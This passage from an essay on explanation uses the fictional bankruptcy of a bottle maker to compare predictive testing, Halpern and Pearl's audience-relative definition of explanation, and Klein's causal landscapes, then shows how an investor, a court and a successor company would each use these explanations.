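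The best test of an explanation is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If the loan payments were draining Calder's cash, it probably paid its suppliers late before the brewery left. The liquidator can write this prediction down before opening the suppliers' files. If Calder paid them on time, the debt explanation becomes less likely. This is a stricter test than asking whether the explanation fits the files she has already read, because people can adjust an explanation to fit what they know.

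She can also make predictions about other companies. If debt was the main problem, bottle makers with similar loans should be struggling even if they have kept their customers. A failed prediction should lower her confidence in this account, but it would not refute it, since Calder may have been unusual.

These standards require more than Weick's plausibility but less than proof. An investigator could meet all of them and still give an unfaithful explanation, because the decisive conversation between two directors may have left no record.

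### Explanations relative to what the audience knows

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations* (2005), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define explanation in a way that takes the audience's uncertainty into account. They start with the set of situations that the audience considers possible. Within that set, something explains an event if it meets four conditions:

1. The event happens in every situation in the set. In other words, the audience already knows that it happened and wants to know why.
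2. In every situation where the proposed explanation holds, it is a cause of the event.
3. It contains nothing unnecessary, so no part of it would do the job alone.
4. It holds in some of the situations but not in all of them, so the audience learns something from it.

Van Fraassen's account depends on what interests the person asking, whereas this one depends on what they already know.

Suppose that, before Calder's accounts are public, people know that heavy debt or the loss of the brewery would each have been enough to close Calder, but they don't know which happened. The three possible situations are debt only, lost brewery only, or both. Even if both happened, each counts as a cause, because Halpern and Pearl allow a factor to be a cause if it would have made the difference under suitably changed circumstances. The debt qualifies because, if Calder had kept the brewery, Calder would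 have failed with the debt and survived without it.

| Audience | Situations it considers possible | Does "heavy debt" explain the failure? | Does "the brewery left" explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reader who knows only that Calder closed | Debt only, brewery only, both | Yes | Yes |
| The bank, which knows the debt was heavy | Debt only, both | No, it already knows this | Yes |
| A driver who knows the deliveries to the brewery stopped | Brewery only, both | Yes | No, he already knows this |

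"Heavy debt and the lost brewery" does not meet the third condition for any of them, because either one alone would have been enough to cause the failure. If the failure had required both and everyone knew that, they could infer from the failure that both had happened. They would then have to look further back for an explanation, such as why the brewery left.

The definition handles differences between audiences well, but an explanation can meet it and still be false. Suppose that the debt closed Calder and the brewery never left. "The brewery left" still meets all four conditions for the bank, because the bank considers it possible and the conditions don't require it to be true. It would explain the failure if it were true, but the bank still has to find out whether it is, perhaps by calling the brewery.

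People may also be unsure how the causes work. If the newspaper reader thinks Calder might have been able to afford a heavy debt, "heavy debt" doesn't meet the second condition, because for all the reader knows, the debt was heavy but harmless. Halpern and Pearl let an explanation include information about how causes work, as in "the debt was heavy, and payments that large were enough to sink a company of Calder's size". They also allow a *partial* explanation, whose quality depends on how likely it is to have been a cause if it is true. If the reader accepts the liquidator's estimate, "heavy debt" is a partial explanation with a score of 0.8.

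That second option is useful when nobody can determine the cause, because it gives a score for how good an explanation is. The score is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. A reader wrongly certain that debt ruins every company would give the same explanation a score of 1.

### Mapping the causes

Halpern and Pearl's third condition keeps explanations short, but someone who wants to avoid Calder's mistakes may need to hear about several causes, even if one was enough. Klein's *causal landscape*, which he describes in the third part of *Explaining Explanation* (2018), suits events with indeterminate causation like this one. This diagram shows many causes of an event and how they led to one another. It highlights the few worth acting on, those that had a large effect and would be fairly easy to reverse.

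A small landscape for Calder might contain these causes, written here as a table:

| Cause | What led to it | Effect on the failure | Ease of changing it in a similar company | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan for a furnace | Optimistic sales forecast | Probably large | Fairly easy | Yes |
| Most sales went to one brewery | Years of easy orders | Probably large | Slow but possible | Yes |
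| The brewery could leave without notice | An old contract | Possibly large | Easy | Yes |
| The brewery switched to cans | Cans became cheaper to transport | Probably large | Nearly impossible | No |
| The office was expensive | The founder liked the view | Small | Easy | No |

The landscape is easier to use than a plain list and leaves out less than a story with a single cause. Someone who disagrees with a highlighted cause can look at the others and argue for highlighting a different one.

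But a cause shown on the diagram may not be real, and the entries for "effect on the failure" are judgements, which are least certain when the true cause is unknown. The chairman could call the loan's effect small, and people using the landscape would then focus on other causes. A neat diagram may also make people think they understand the failure better than the evidence justifies. Writing the evidence and the level of confidence next to each cause would help, and the words "probably" and "possibly" are a start here.

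### What an investor, a court and a successor need

Leake argued that the best explanation of a bankruptcy depends on how its audience plans to use it. Three audiences would use the same explanations of Calder's failure differently.

| Audience | One-cause story: "debt closed Calder" | Full list of 20 causes | Causal landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor with shares in other bottle makers | Quick, but may miss the risk in a company without debt | Covers the risks but doesn't rank them | Useful if she also reads the causes that nobody can change |
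| A court deciding whether the directors are liable | Assumes what the court has to decide | Includes the rival causes among many irrelevant ones | Shows how causes connect, but highlights them for the wrong purpose |
| A successor company that buys the furnace | Warns it about debt only | Contains more than it can fix | Shows what to change first |

Suppose the investor owns shares in Ashby, which has heavy debts and many customers, and Brook, which has no debts but sells nearly all its bottles to one brewery. If she hears only that debt closed Calder, she may sell Ashby and keep Brook, which would be a mistake if Calder actually closed because it lost its brewery customer. She would see from the landscape that both companies are at risk. But she should also consider the causes it doesn't highlight. The move from bottles to cans isn't highlighted because nobody can easily reverse it, yet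 it may be the best reason to sell both.

If shareholders sue the directors for taking out the loan, the court has the narrower task of deciding whether the directors acted wrongly and whether the loan caused the loss. Failure rates alone might not show that the loan more likely than not caused the loss, but the liquidator's 80% would, if the court accepted her estimates. The court also needs to examine the evidence for each rival cause, which a landscape without sources would not provide. The cause that is easiest to change is not necessarily anyone's fault. Calder's old contract, for example, might have been sensible when the directors signed it.

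The successor company gains most from the landscape. If it is told only the story about debt, it may borrow very little and then sign a contract with a single supermarket. With a list of 20 causes, it might start by moving to a cheaper office. The landscape gives it reason to borrow less, find more customers and ask large ones for six months' notice.

The successor can do all three without knowing which cause was decisive, but the court can't avoid the question because it has to decide for one side or the other. An unknown cause therefore matters less to an audience that can cheaply guard against several possibilities at once. If the successor could afford either to pay off its loan or to look for new customers, but not both, the difference between 80% and 50% would matter to it as well.
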